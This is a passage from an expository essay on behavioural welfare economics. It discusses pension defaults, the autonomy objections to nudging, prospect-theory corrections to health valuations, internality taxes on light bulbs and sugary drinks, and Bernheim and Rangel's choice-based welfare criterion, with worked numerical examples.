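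The catch-up gives Thaler and Sunstein some support, because it suggests that many workers wanted to save and the default only got them started sooner. For those workers, however, the default mattered less than the enrolment figures implied. The withdrawals are harder to interpret. A worker who cashes in $900 when she leaves a job may be paying her rent, undoing an enrolment she never wanted, or giving in to the impatience that automatic enrolment was supposed to counteract. To apply the "as judged by themselves" test, an analyst must know which of these reasons she had, and account records alone don't show it.

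### Why the best default depends on the reason people stay

Even if everyone agreed that only workers' own interests mattered, an employer would still have to choose a default contribution rate. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) compared several explanations for why people stay at the default. Opting out may take real effort, people may procrastinate or not pay attention, or the default may act as an anchor that shifts the rate they consider sensible. Bernheim and his co-authors found that almost any default rate could be best, depending on the explanation and on which choices the analyst accepts as evidence of welfare. The most robust cases were for the highest rate that the employer matches and, contrary to common wisdom, for zero.

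A simplified example shows how both could be right. Suppose an employer matches contributions up to 6 per cent of pay. Six of its ten workers would do best to save 6 per cent and the other four 3 per cent. A worker left at the wrong one of these rates loses $200, and one left at zero loses $400. All ten behave as though changing the rate would cost them $250, which is roughly what Choukhmane estimates. They therefore accept a $200 loss but act to avoid a $400 one.

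| Default rate | What the workers do | Total loss if switching really costs $250 | Total loss if switching really costs $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | All stay, four at the wrong rate | $800 | $800 |
| 3% | All stay, six at the wrong rate | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| 0 | All ten switch to their best rate | $2,500 | $200 |

If the $250 is a genuine cost, perhaps because working out a pension takes a long and unpleasant evening, the employer should choose 6 per cent. If the form takes ten minutes and the rest of the $250 reflects procrastination, zero is best because everyone dislikes it enough to make a decision. The workers behave identically in both cases, so the employer cannot tell from their behaviour under these defaults which column applies. Anchoring would undermine the table, because if the default changes the rate that workers think is right for them, the "best rate" depends on the default.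 The workers would then all be in Mary's position.

There is some evidence about which explanation of default effects is right. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Default enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50 per cent match would have. After further experiments, they attributed the effect mainly to the mental effort of thinking through the options and to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Choukhmane's 2019 draft found that participation fell when firms raised an existing default rate, which the burden of opting out can explain but anchoring cannot.

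The employer cannot tell from either result how much of the $250 to count. Present bias looks like the kind of self-control failure the test is meant to correct, but mental effort is a less clear case. The test relies on the choices of a hypothetical person with unlimited cognitive ability, for whom the evening of pension arithmetic would be no burden, but the actual worker has to sit through it.

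In Choukhmane's draft, the best default still depends on a value judgement. A policy-maker who is as patient as the workers, and has no special concern for the poor, should leave people to opt in, because tax breaks and matching already lead them to save too much for retirement. A policy-maker who is more patient than the workers, or cares more about inequality, should set a default near the highest matched rate. The standard "as judged by themselves" would seem to require using the workers' own degree of patience, unless their impatience is itself a mistake. So the case for automatic enrolment rests partly on a claim that workers make mistakes and partly on a separate concern for low earners.

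### Whether a nudge bypasses a person's reasoning

In 2010 the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch raised a different objection, that a person can keep all her options and still lose some control over how she decides between them. They see something paternalistic, and not just kind, in policies that exploit people's "psychological foibles for their own benefit" (quoted in Collins 2018, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). They also say that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing" (discussed in Gingerich 2015, *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*). To the extent that a nudge is an attempt to undermine someone's deliberation, they regard it as a threat to liberty in a broad sense.

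Patients are much more likely to agree to an operation when they hear that 90 per cent of people are still alive five years later than when they hear that 10 per cent are dead. A surgeon who talks about survival because more patients then agree tells no lies and removes no options, but she is relying on a quirk in the patient's thinking rather than on the reasons for the operation.

Sunstein and Thaler had anticipated a version of this worry. They wrote that autonomy matters in its own right, but that in the settings they discuss it would be "fanatical" to let it trump every consideration of welfare, and that the freedom to opt out respects it adequately. This does not fully answer Hausman and Welch, who grant that the options remain. The better reply is that many nudges don't bypass reasoning. Sunstein's examples include calorie labels on menus and text messages that remind a heart patient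 to take his pills, and both give people something to reason with. Where some influence is unavoidable, as with a pension default, replacing a saving default with a non-saving one would not engage people's reasoning any better.

That reply works less well for the surgeon, who can give both figures. The argument that steering is unavoidable depends on there being no neutral alternative, and sometimes there is one.

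Later philosophers have mostly tried to separate acceptable nudges from manipulative ones. *The Heteronomy of Choice Architecture* (2015) denies that arranging choices necessarily subjects people to someone else's will. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well while being nudged, but sees a danger that designers will rely on this ability to lead people towards the designers' own ends. Andreas Schmidt, in *The Power to Nudge*, discusses the complaint that nudges are too inconspicuous for citizens to hold governments to account for them. Hausman's later work is more favourable to intervention. Hausman (2018) thinks it obvious that people often judge badly when trying to benefit themselves, and describes a domain in which paternalistic policy is attractive.

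The freedom to opt out protects people less when they do not know there is something to opt out of. Germany introduced automatic enrolment in its public pension system for low-income employees. Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter found in *Opt-in or Opt-out?* that this raised participation by 23 percentage points, even though most people actively opted out. The default had a stronger effect on people who did not know whether they were enrolled. The objection is serious in their case, because they can hardly have judged an arrangement they were unaware of.

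An employer could instead require every new worker to choose. This gets workers to think about the decision, and Thaler and Sunstein report that it produces more enrolment than an opt-in form but less than automatic enrolment. They also point out that many employees do not want to choose, so an employer who makes them choose for their own good is being paternalistic too.

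## Estimating the mistake and subtracting it: health choices, light bulbs and sugary drinks

An employer who sets a pension default cannot tell from account records how much of a worker's reluctance to switch reflects a real cost and how much is procrastination. Some economists try to answer such questions by estimating how far an error has shifted people's choices. They then subtract that shift and calculate what a treatment, a subsidy or a ban is worth to the people it affects, much as in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The method requires a benchmark, a choice they are prepared to treat as free of the error, and most of the disagreement about their results is about this benchmark.

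### A patient's answers with the biases taken out

Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient with chronic back pain. The patient once answered a health survey that included a question called the standard gamble, which described an operation that would either restore her to full health or kill her. She had to name the chance of success at which she would be indifferent between having the operation and living with the pain, and she said 90 per cent. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90 under expected utility theory, so life with back pain must also be worth 0.90 to her.

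A second question, the time trade-off, asked how many of her remaining 20 years she would give up to be rid of the pain. She said 3.9, which leaves 16.1 years and gives a value of 16.1/20, or 0.81. The patient is invented, but the discrepancy is typical. *QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) reports that standard gambles systematically produce higher values than time trade-offs for the same state of health.

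Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, blamed discrepancies of this kind on the assumption that people answer such questions as expected utility theory says they should. They used Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory to describe how people actually answer. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. People also treat high probabilities as though they were lower and small ones as though they were higher.

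Suppose that the patient's reference point is her present life with back pain, and call its value u. The operation offers her a gain of 1 − u if it works and a loss of u if it kills her. Write w+ and w− for the weights she gives to the probabilities of gains and losses, and L for the extra weight she gives to losses. She is indifferent when the two sides balance:

w+(p) × (1 − u) = L × w−(1 − p) × u,

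which rearranges to

u = w+(p) / (w+(p) + L × w−(1 − p)).

If she took probabilities at face value and weighted losses and gains equally, this would reduce to u = p, the ordinary answer. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated L at 2.25 and fitted the probability weights with w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g), where g is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 90 per cent chance of cure then gets a weight of 0.71 and a 10 per cent chance of death gets 0.17. The corrected value is 0.71 / (0.71 + 2.25 × 0.17), or about 0.65 instead of 0.90. Correcting for loss aversion alone would give 0.80, and for probability weighting alone 0.81.

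The same 0.65 also explains her other answer. If she values each year equally, giving up 3.9 years gains her 0.35 for each of the 16.1 years she keeps, or 5.6 in total. She loses 0.65 for each year she gives up, and 3.9 × 0.65 × 2.25 is about 5.7, so the gain and the loss nearly balance. The main attraction of the method is that a single value explains two answers that seemed to contradict each other.

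Suppose the available operation has an 80 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of killing her. The uncorrected value favours not operating, since 0.90 is more than 0.80. The corrected value favours operating at any risk of death up to 35 per cent, although the patient said she would accept no more than 10 per cent.

Health services use the same kind of answer to set budgets. They multiply years of life by these values to get quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), then compare treatments by cost per QALY. Curing the patient's back pain for 20 years produces 2 QALYs at the uncorrected value and 7 at the corrected one. Keeping someone with the same pain alive for ten more years produces 9 QALYs uncorrected and 6.5 corrected. The correction therefore moves money towards curing chronic conditions and away from prolonging the lives of people who have them.

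There is reasonable evidence that the correction makes the answers to different questions agree. Bleichrodt and his co-authors compared the standard gamble's approach, which fixes the certain outcome and varies the probability, with one that fixes the gamble and asks which certain outcome would be just as good. The correction removed the discrepancies between the two in their experiment. Lipman and colleagues measured loss aversion, probability weighting and the value of later years separately for each of 99 Rotterdam students, who imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years to live. The standard gamble and the time trade-off gave significantly different values for three states of health before correction, and the differences disappeared afterwards. An earlier study of 45 healthy people who valued six states of rheumatoid arthritis, *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time tradeoff utilities*,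 argued that time trade-off scores are too high, as the 0.81 is in the example.

The formula depends on the patient's reference point. It no longer applies if she thinks of full health as normal and the pain as a loss. Lipman and his co-authors cite earlier work suggesting that people usually take the certain outcome in a standard gamble as their reference point, but they knew of no such research on the time trade-off.

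Treating the gap between 0.90 and 0.65 as a mistake also requires assuming that expected utility theory describes how the patient ought to decide. Infante and colleagues note that Bleichrodt and his co-authors are committed to this assumption, calling the theory "the right normative model for decision under uncertainty". Bleichrodt and his co-authors attribute a patient's inconsistent answers to defects in the survey used to measure her values. They would prefer to interview her face to face so that she can reconsider those answers, and they propose the formula for cases where an interview isn't possible.

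This defence is better than it may look, because the doctor has to use some number, and 0.90 isn't the patient's unprocessed opinion either. It comes from applying the expected utility formula to someone who doesn't behave as the formula assumes.

But the experiments suggest only that prospect theory captures how people answer. They leave open whether the patient's extra dread of losing her life is a distortion or one of the things she cares about. Lipman and his co-authors decline to call loss aversion irrational, and they correct for it only to make the methods agree. The prospect theory model that yields 0.65 also predicts that the patient would refuse the operation if she woke up. Her doctor would be acting on a value she has never expressed and might not recognise even after an explanation.

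### Setting a tax equal to the mistake

A tax on sugary drinks falls on everyone who buys them, including people who aren't making a mistake, so the analyst has to decide how to average over mistakes of different sizes. Doctors don't have to do this because they can apply a correction to one patient at a time.

Economists call the harm people do to themselves through mistaken choices an internality, by analogy with an externality such as pollution, which harms other people. Suppose a can of cola costs $1.00 to produce and sells at that price plus a tax. The government returns the revenue in equal shares, so the tax payments themselves are neither a gain nor a loss overall. When the government raises the tax from 20 to 21 cents, ten people stop buying. Each was willing to pay about $1.20, so by her own reckoning the can was worth 20 cents more to her than it cost to make.

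Six of the ten had overlooked harm to their health worth 50 cents a can. A can was therefore worth 30 cents less to each of them than it cost, so together they gain $1.80 by giving it up. The other four had overlooked nothing, and together they lose 80 cents' worth of enjoyment. The increase therefore produces a net gain of $1.00. If the same mix of people drops out at higher prices, the next increases compare as follows.

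| Tax already in place | Gain to the six who were mistaken | Loss to the four who were not | Net effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 6 × 30 cents = $1.80 | 4 × 20 cents = $0.80 | +$1.00 |
| 30 cents | 6 × 20 cents = $1.20 | 4 × 30 cents = $1.20 | 0 |
| 40 cents | 6 × 10 cents = $0.60 | 4 × 40 cents = $1.60 | −$1.00 |

The best tax is 30 cents, the average internality among the ten (six times 50 cents, divided by ten). In general, someone who gives up the can at a tax of t loses t in enjoyment and avoids harm of b, so raising the tax does good as long as the average b among those about to stop exceeds t. A man who overlooks $2 of harm per can but would pay $5 for one doesn't affect the calculation, because no likely tax would stop him from buying it. The rule therefore uses the average internality of buyers at the margin rather than of all buyers.

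Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, prove the equivalent rule for subsidies. The rule extends the economist Peter Diamond's 1973 result that the best tax on an externality equals the average harm done by marginal buyers. They point out that the analyst doesn't need to know whether people are ignorant, inattentive or impatient, only the mistake's value in money at each price. The rule also implies that if some people overrate a product and others underrate it, and the errors cancel out at every price, the best tax is zero however many people are wrong.

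### Light bulbs before and after the facts

Allcott and Taubinsky applied the rule to compact fluorescent bulbs, or CFLs. A CFL uses a quarter of the electricity of an incandescent bulb and lasts about eight times as long, which saved an American household about $5 a year per bulb. Yet in 2010 only 28 per cent of the sockets that could hold a CFL had one. Many countries banned incandescents, and an American law of 2007 set efficiency standards that ordinary incandescents could not meet. The US government estimated that the standards would save consumers $27 billion to $64 billion over 30 years, and that the benefit from lower carbon emissions would be no more than $16 billion. The case for the standards therefore rested mostly on the idea that people were making a mistake by not buying efficient bulbs. But people may instead have avoided CFLs because they disliked the light, the slow warm-up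 or the mercury.

The main experiment took place online with a nationally representative sample of Americans, 1,533 of whom finished. Each participant had $10 to spend and chose between one CFL and a pack of four incandescents at 15 different pairs of prices. They then saw two screens of information and made the same 15 choices again. The researchers picked one of the 30 choices at random, posted the chosen bulbs and charged the price, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

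Most people saw a screen explaining that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a CFL, including the bulbs. A quiz question followed, and 89 per cent eventually gave the right answer, $40. Some of this group also read about the mercury in CFLs and their warm-up time. A control group read about the number of light bulbs in the country and sales trends.

The information raised the average premium people would pay for the CFL over the incandescents by $2.30. When the two packages cost the same, 77 per cent of the informed group chose the CFL, about 12 percentage points more than in the control group. This effect is modest, given that people were told of a $40 saving. Allcott and Taubinsky calculate that if only a fifth of shoppers ignored energy costs altogether, the average mistake would be about $7.

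Because each person chose both before and after, the researchers could estimate the mistake separately for people at each starting valuation, as the rule about marginal buyers requires. Some steps of their calculation are below. A negative valuation means that the people who switch at that step prefer incandescents unless the CFL is cheaper by that amount.

| CFL subsidy rises to | Switchers' own valuation of the CFL | Average mistake | Packages that switch | Effect per package sold | Running total |
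|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | −$0.50 | $2.11 | 12.6% | +$0.20 | +$0.20 |
| $3 | −$2.50 | $3.41 | 2.8% | +$0.03 | +$0.26 |
| $4 | −$3.50 | $1.77 | 3.0% | −$0.05 | +$0.21 |
| Ban on incandescents | −$15.00 | $1.77 | 4.3% | −$0.57 | −$0.44 |

The first dollar of subsidy wins over people who were nearly indifferent and had underrated the CFL by about $2, so most of the benefit comes from the first dollars spent. The best subsidy is $3, a little more than the $1 or $2 per bulb that electricity companies were typically offering. A ban also forces CFLs on people who strongly prefer incandescents even after reading the facts, and overall it does more harm than good.

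The estimated harm from a ban depends heavily on the last 4.3 per cent of packages. The buyers of these packages chose incandescents at every price on offer, so the experiment didn't show the most they would pay for them. The $15 is roughly what people with such extreme preferences said they would pay when the researchers asked them hypothetically. Using $12 or $20 instead changes the loss to $0.34 or $0.60, so the ban still causes a loss in both cases.

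Treating the $2.30 as a mistake requires what Allcott and Taubinsky call a pure nudge. The screens must give people all the relevant facts about energy costs, make them attend fully to those facts, and affect their choices in no other way. Participants may have valued CFLs more because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to buy the bulbs. But those who also read about the drawbacks of CFLs should have been less likely to guess this, and their valuations rose by almost as much. Participants also disagreed about what the study was for. Some people may not have taken the facts in, however. The 30 per cent who later gave the right figure for the savings had responded more strongly than average. Scaling up everyone's mistake to match their response cuts the loss from a ban to $0.22 but does not turn it into a gain. Allcott and Taubinsky still describe the pure nudge assumption as perhaps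 the greatest weakness of their approach.

A second experiment gives some reason to think the online figure is too high. In four large home improvement shops, research assistants surveyed 1,087 customers on an iPad and showed a random half of them the energy costs of the bulbs they planned to buy. The information had no detectable effect on purchases, while an extra 20 per cent off CFLs raised their market share by about 10 percentage points. Perhaps aisle displays had already informed everyone, or shoppers with other things to buy didn't absorb the message. Allcott and Taubinsky add that an average mistake of $2 is compatible with no change in market share. In their online data, the information shifted as many purchases as a price cut of only 94 cents, though the directly measured mistake among people at the margin was $2.11. Changes in market share don't show whether the people a subsidy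 would sway are the ones making the largest mistakes.

One of their robustness checks reverses the conclusion. After reading about the $40 saving, a surprisingly large group of people still valued the two packages almost equally. If they had fully counted the saving, they would all have had to dislike CFLs by almost exactly $40, which would be a strange coincidence. They may have expected to break or throw away the bulb long before it wore out, in which case they were right to discount the saving. Or they may have given too little weight to a benefit that arrives a few cents at a time, and reading about the saving might not correct that. If their indifference was this kind of mistake, then by a rough calculation the best subsidy is $8 and a ban brings a gain of $1.22 per package.

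So the same choices support opposite conclusions about the ban, depending on how the analyst interprets people whose choices don't change after they read the facts. Allcott and Taubinsky's main estimate assumes that these people's choices reflect their true preferences. This gives their benchmark an advantage over the formula for the patient, because people change their valuations themselves.

### Sugary drinks and the well-informed shopper

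This kind of experiment is less useful for sugary drinks, because information doesn't give people self-control. Someone may know all about sugar and still drink more cola than she thinks she should. In their 2019 paper *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky therefore compared people with one another.

The researchers surveyed a market research panel of American households that scan their groceries at home. The survey tested knowledge of nutrition and asked people how far they agreed that they had sugary drinks more often than they should. The researchers then estimated how purchases varied with the answers among households that were similar in other respects, such as income and education. Their benchmark is a household that knows as much about nutrition as a dietitian and reports no problem of self-control.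 With the same knowledge and self-control, the average household would buy about a third less than it does.

To set a tax, the researchers had to convert this quantity into money, so they asked what price rise would cut purchases by as much. Suppose, in round numbers, that drinks cost 4 cents an ounce and that a 10 per cent price rise cuts purchases by 14 per cent. A cut of a third then corresponds to a price rise of about 24 per cent, so the internality is about 1 cent an ounce. The light bulb results are a reason for caution, because there a price equivalent greatly understated the mistake. The soda study, however, makes the conversion for each household rather than for the whole market.

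The recommended national tax was between 1 and 2.1 cents an ounce, or 12 to 25 cents on a standard American can. This rate reflects the average internality as well as the medical costs that drinkers pass on to others through insurance and taxes. It also allows for the usual objection to such taxes, which is that poorer households drink more, so the tax takes a larger share of their income. But the study estimated that poorer households also made larger mistakes, so they gain more from being discouraged. For a single city, the best tax could be as much as 60 per cent lower, because people can drive outside the city to shop.

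The gap in purchases measures a mistake only if well-informed, self-controlled households like sugary drinks and care about their health as much as other households do. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky defend this assumption by asking people about both and controlling for their answers. Economists had earlier made a similar comparison between pharmacists, who mostly buy the shop's own brand of headache pill, and other customers. The assumption is easier to defend there, because own-brand and branded pills contain the same drug and pharmacists have no obvious reason to differ from others in their taste for packaging.

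Survey questions about taste are crude, however, and people who care more about their health are more likely to learn about nutrition. If half of the measured gap is a difference in taste, the internality falls by half, and the case for the tax depends more on the costs to other people. Studies of drug insurance, cigarettes and cars face the same difficulty.

Another weakness of the self-control question is that people who drink a lot of cola are more likely to say they drink too much of it, even if they enjoy it and would not choose differently on reflection. Someone who agrees with the statement may regret her habit and welcome a tax that helped her cut down, or she may only know that her doctor would tell her to drink less. The study's estimate counts agreement as evidence of the same mistake in both cases.

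## Trusting only the choices that do not conflict: Bernheim and Rangel

To measure shoppers' mistakes, Allcott and Taubinsky had to treat the choices people made after reading the facts as correct. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a method that can do without such a benchmark. It belongs to behavioural welfare economics, which measures welfare while accepting that people choose inconsistently or by mistake. The analyst follows a person's choices where they agree. Where they conflict, the analyst leaves open which option is better, unless there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options in some of those choices.

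### An apple, a chocolate bar and crisps

In this framework, a choice situation is a set of options together with the conditions under which someone chooses. Bernheim and Rangel call a condition ancillary if it may affect what she picks but a planner would ignore it when judging how good the options are for her. Examples are the order of a menu, which option is the default, and when she decides.

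When it isn't obvious whether a feature belongs to the options or to the conditions, one way to decide is to imagine a planner choosing on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if the planner picks it, so colour belongs to the option. "Picked by Nadia a week in advance" is no longer true if the planner picks, so the time of choice is an ancillary condition. Hunger at the time of eating belongs to the option, because eating a snack is a different experience for someone who is hungry. But an Amsterdam office worker's hunger while ordering next week's snack is an ancillary condition, because it would not be part of the choice if a planner placed the order.

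Option x ranks above option y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the other options and under every ancillary condition. Suppose Nadia picks an office snack either a week ahead or when the trolley arrives, and chooses as follows.

| Available | Her choice a week ahead | Her choice on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, chocolate bar | Apple | Chocolate bar |
| Apple, crisps | Apple | Crisps |
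| Chocolate bar, crisps | Chocolate bar | Chocolate bar |
| All three | Apple | Chocolate bar |

Nadia never takes crisps when she could have chocolate, so chocolate P* crisps. The apple and the chocolate are unranked because she takes each of them at one time or the other, and the apple and the crisps are also unranked. An office manager with room for only chocolate or crisps therefore knows to stock chocolate for her, but her choices don't settle whether to stock apples or crisps.

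### Why the ranking never goes round in a circle

Suppose P* put the apple above the chocolate, the chocolate above the crisps and the crisps above the apple, and Nadia is choosing from all three. She can't take the chocolate, because the apple is there, or the crisps, because the chocolate is there, or the apple, because the crisps are there. So she takes nothing, which contradicts the assumption that she always picks something. The same argument rules out longer circles.

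The proof assumes that Nadia chooses something from any set she faces, and that the analyst knows or can predict what she would choose from every finite set of options, including sets of more than two. Bernheim and Rangel show why the larger sets matter with a case much like the intransitive chooser that Dietrich and colleagues describe. Leaving aside the time of day, suppose someone chooses the apple over the chocolate, the chocolate over the crisps and the crisps over the apple. Judged by pairs alone, every snack ranks below another. But if she chooses the apple when offered all three, the crisps no longer rank above it, because she has chosen the apple with crisps available. The apple still ranks above the chocolate and the chocolate above the crisps, and nothing ranks above the apple.

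This ranking isn't transitive, since the apple and the crisps remain unranked. But every finite set has at least one option that no other option beats, which is enough for a planner to work with. The analyst also doesn't have to call any of the choices a mistake.

P* ranks as many pairs as any criterion can without overruling a choice. If another criterion ranks x above y and P* does not, then the person chose y in some accepted situation where x was available, and the other criterion overrules that choice.

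A price can come out as a range for the same reason. Bernheim gives the example of someone who would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is framed. He concludes only that owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her. In the coffee mug example, a person who behaved like the median chooser in one setting and the median seller in another would value a mug at between $3.12 and $7.12. Giving her one is worthwhile if it costs $2 and wasteful if it costs $10, but if it costs $5, the analyst can't tell which.

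These ranges make it hard to assess nudges with P*. If a person chose an option from a set in a situation the analyst accepts, P* ranks nothing else in that set above it. A new default changes neither the options nor their prices, so its effect on the person's welfare is always ambiguous. To claim that automatic enrolment made a worker better off, an advocate of nudging must first give a reason for disregarding the worker's choice when she had to opt in.

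### Which choices an analyst may exclude

Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to disregard some choices. P* depends only on the remaining ones, called welfare-relevant choices, which the analyst accepts as evidence of what is good for the chooser. Excluding a choice may add rankings to P* but can never remove one, because fewer choices are left to contradict a ranking.

Suppose a colleague wrongly told Nadia, just before the trolley came, that the apples were left over from last week. Her on-the-day choices involving an apple would then rest on a false belief. Or suppose she had misread "apple" on the order form as apple cake, so that her advance choices were based on a mistake.

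| Choices excluded | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| None | Chocolate above crisps, apple unranked against both |
| On-the-day choices involving the apple | Apple, then chocolate, then crisps |
| Advance choices involving the apple | Chocolate, then crisps, then apple |

The apple goes from best to worst depending on which choices the analyst excludes, so the test for exclusion matters a great deal. In 2016 Bernheim proposed a test based on two kinds of judgement. Direct judgements concern outcomes people care about for their own sake, and indirect judgements concern the means of getting them. For example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, and has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both before, but she misremembers the pears as bananas, so she takes the yellow box. If she had looked again, she would have taken the red one.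 Her mistake was in her indirect judgement about the boxes, not her direct judgement about fruit.

An analyst may set aside Norma's choice of box because she had the facts wrong. But if the analyst merely thinks she ought to prefer pears, Bernheim sees no objective ground for putting that opinion above hers. This gives analysts less room to override choices than Thaler and Sunstein's test, which is also based on what someone would choose with complete self-control.

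The 2008 paper similarly defines a mistake as a choice that someone makes while misperceiving the options and that conflicts with choices they make without the misperception. To identify a mistake, the analyst therefore needs both a conflicting choice and evidence about attention, memory, forecasting or learning. For example, Americans in Britain step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Their choices when they are paying attention show that they don't want to be run over. In another example, someone picks one option when a clerk describes the alternatives aloud and another when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the analyst should trust the choice the person made after hearing the full description.

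### The trouble with temptation

If Nadia was under no false impression at either time, the apple and the chocolate stay unranked. As with the Amsterdam snacks, there is a case for following either the advance choice or the one made on the day. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that asking Nadia which choice she wants others to respect would add another choice without settling the conflict. She would have to answer before the trolley arrives, so she would be judging in advance, and the dispute is about whether such judgements deserve priority.

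This restraint can leave very few options ranked. Suppose Nadia gives anything that happens after today 95 per cent of the weight she would give it today, and is otherwise perfectly patient. If asked only once, she would accept just over $95 now instead of $100 in 30 days. But she could also be given the choice each day. On day 29 she would take just over $95 that day rather than wait until day 30 for the $100. On day 28, foreseeing this, she would take just over $90. Working back to today, she would settle for about $21 (100 × 0.95^30), although she could have had $100 by waiting. Every sum between $21 and $95 today is therefore unranked against the $100. For a delay of a year, the lower figure is far less than a cent.

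Bernheim and Rangel accept that with a bias of this size their criterion may help with short bouts of procrastination but not with retirement. They consider narrowing it by excluding decisions that people make in stages, arguing that such decisions do not reflect a single coherent point of view. The best savings plan is then the one the person would commit to at the start. This is convenient for pensions, but the exclusion no longer depends on anyone having misunderstood their choice. They also concede that any behaviour looks coherent if the analyst examines a small enough part of it.

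Their treatment of addiction stays closer to the test. Drawing on neuroscience, they argue that repeated drug use damages the brain's system for predicting how rewarding something will be, so that sights and situations associated with the drug trigger a false forecast. Choices made around those cues are then misinformed in much the same way as Norma's choice of box. If the neuroscience is right, this is a good reason to give more weight to what addicts choose when the cues are absent. The argument doesn't obviously extend to chocolate, and an analyst who stretched "false forecast" to cover every temptation would be back to preferring the prudent choice.

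Bernheim doubts that people have "true preferences". He thinks they probably weigh up different parts of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and may weigh them differently each time. This makes him a less obvious target for the charge that correcting choices presupposes a consistent reasoner inside each person, and Thoma (2020) defends the framework against it. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, accepts that leaving conflicts unresolved assumes no such reasoner. He objects to the framework's exclusion of some choices, and his main example is an experiment on compound interest.

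### One investment described in two ways

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, asked people what various investments were worth to them. Each investment was described in two ways, and participants were not told that the descriptions were equivalent. One gave the sum invested, the daily interest rate and the number of days, while the other gave only the final payment and its date. For instance, $10 invested for 36 days at 2 per cent a day, compounded daily, pays about $20 at the end of the 36 days.

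Suppose a participant would swap $20 in 36 days for $16 today. When she is shown the interest rate instead of the final payment, she adds 20 cents a day and forgets that interest earns interest, so she expects about $17 and values the investment at roughly $14. The $2 gap measures her error. If someone offers her the investment for $15, she turns it down and loses $1 by her own valuation. The researchers don't need to know whether she is too impatient, because impatience lowers both valuations and they measure only the difference.

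They used this gap to compare two versions of a lesson on compound interest based on a popular investment guide. One had only the teaching material, and the other added practice questions with individual feedback. By the usual measures, both worked about equally well. People scored higher on a test of compound interest and valued interest-bearing investments more, which looked like progress because most people underestimate how fast compound interest grows. But only the version with practice and feedback reduced the average gap between the paired valuations.

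Without practice, the lesson raised valuations whatever mistake people had been making. Some who had undervalued the investments now overvalued them, and those who had already overestimated growth became less accurate. The researchers then tested the lesson's rhetoric and substance separately. A version with little except the rhetoric, including a remark attributed to Einstein about the power of compound interest, raised valuations about as much as the full lesson but hardly affected test scores. A version with only the substance raised test scores but hardly affected valuations, so the higher valuations didn't come from the arithmetic participants had learned.

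The result is a warning for studies like Allcott and Taubinsky's, because a lesson can change people's choices without improving their understanding. The stakes in such experiments are small, but Ambuehl and his co-authors doubt that people think harder about their pensions. They cite a survey in which 58 per cent of non-faculty staff at an American university had spent less than an hour deciding how much to save for retirement and where to invest it.

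### Is the final payment the correct description?

Sugden agrees that the two versions describe the same investment and that valuing them differently is inconsistent, but he denies that this shows which valuation is wrong. Investment firms advertise their funds both by annual return and by what $1,000 would have become, and he compares these descriptions to different languages. We can translate between them with the rules of compound interest, but those rules don't make either description more correct.

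Bernheim answers, in a passage Sugden quotes, that the method assumes only that a participant's "concerns are limited to the magnitudes of the immediate and delayed payoffs". Sugden replies that one could equally say her concerns are limited to the size of the return. He argues that to isolate a factual error, the analyst has to suppose that she works out the final payment and then discounts it at a rate she already has in mind, which people without financial training probably don't do. He also considers it elitist to conclude that people make mistakes in everyday decisions because they don't know the mathematics that economists use.

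Bernheim has the stronger argument when the participant is mistaken about what she will receive. She will spend dollars, so if she expects $17 and receives $20, she was wrong about the investment, as Norma was about the box. He has also suggested checking which information people would pay for. Someone who sees only the interest rate may be willing to pay to learn the final amount, while someone who sees the final amount may not pay anything to learn the rate.

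Sugden's point still has some force, though, because the interest rate can also be informative. A participant who takes $16 today over $20 in 36 days is turning down a return of more than 800 per cent a year. If told this, she might well reconsider, and taking the $16 would then look like the mistake. The experiment is good evidence of how well people work out payments from interest rates, but weaker evidence that stating only the payment shows what the money is worth to them.

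### Learning from people who choose the same way regardless

If a worker joins the pension scheme when joining is the default and stays out when it isn't, P* does not rank the two options for her. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2020) try to learn about the preferences of such workers from colleagues who make the same choice whatever the default. They illustrate their methods with data on automatic enrolment.

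Initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent after the change that Madrian and Shea studied. If a default never drives anyone in the opposite direction, so that nobody opts out merely because the employer signed her up, then out of every 100 workers, 49 join under either default, 14 stay out under either, and 37 go along with whatever the default is. Among the 63 who choose consistently, 49, or 78 per cent, want to be in the scheme. The analyst can work this out without seeing any worker face both defaults.

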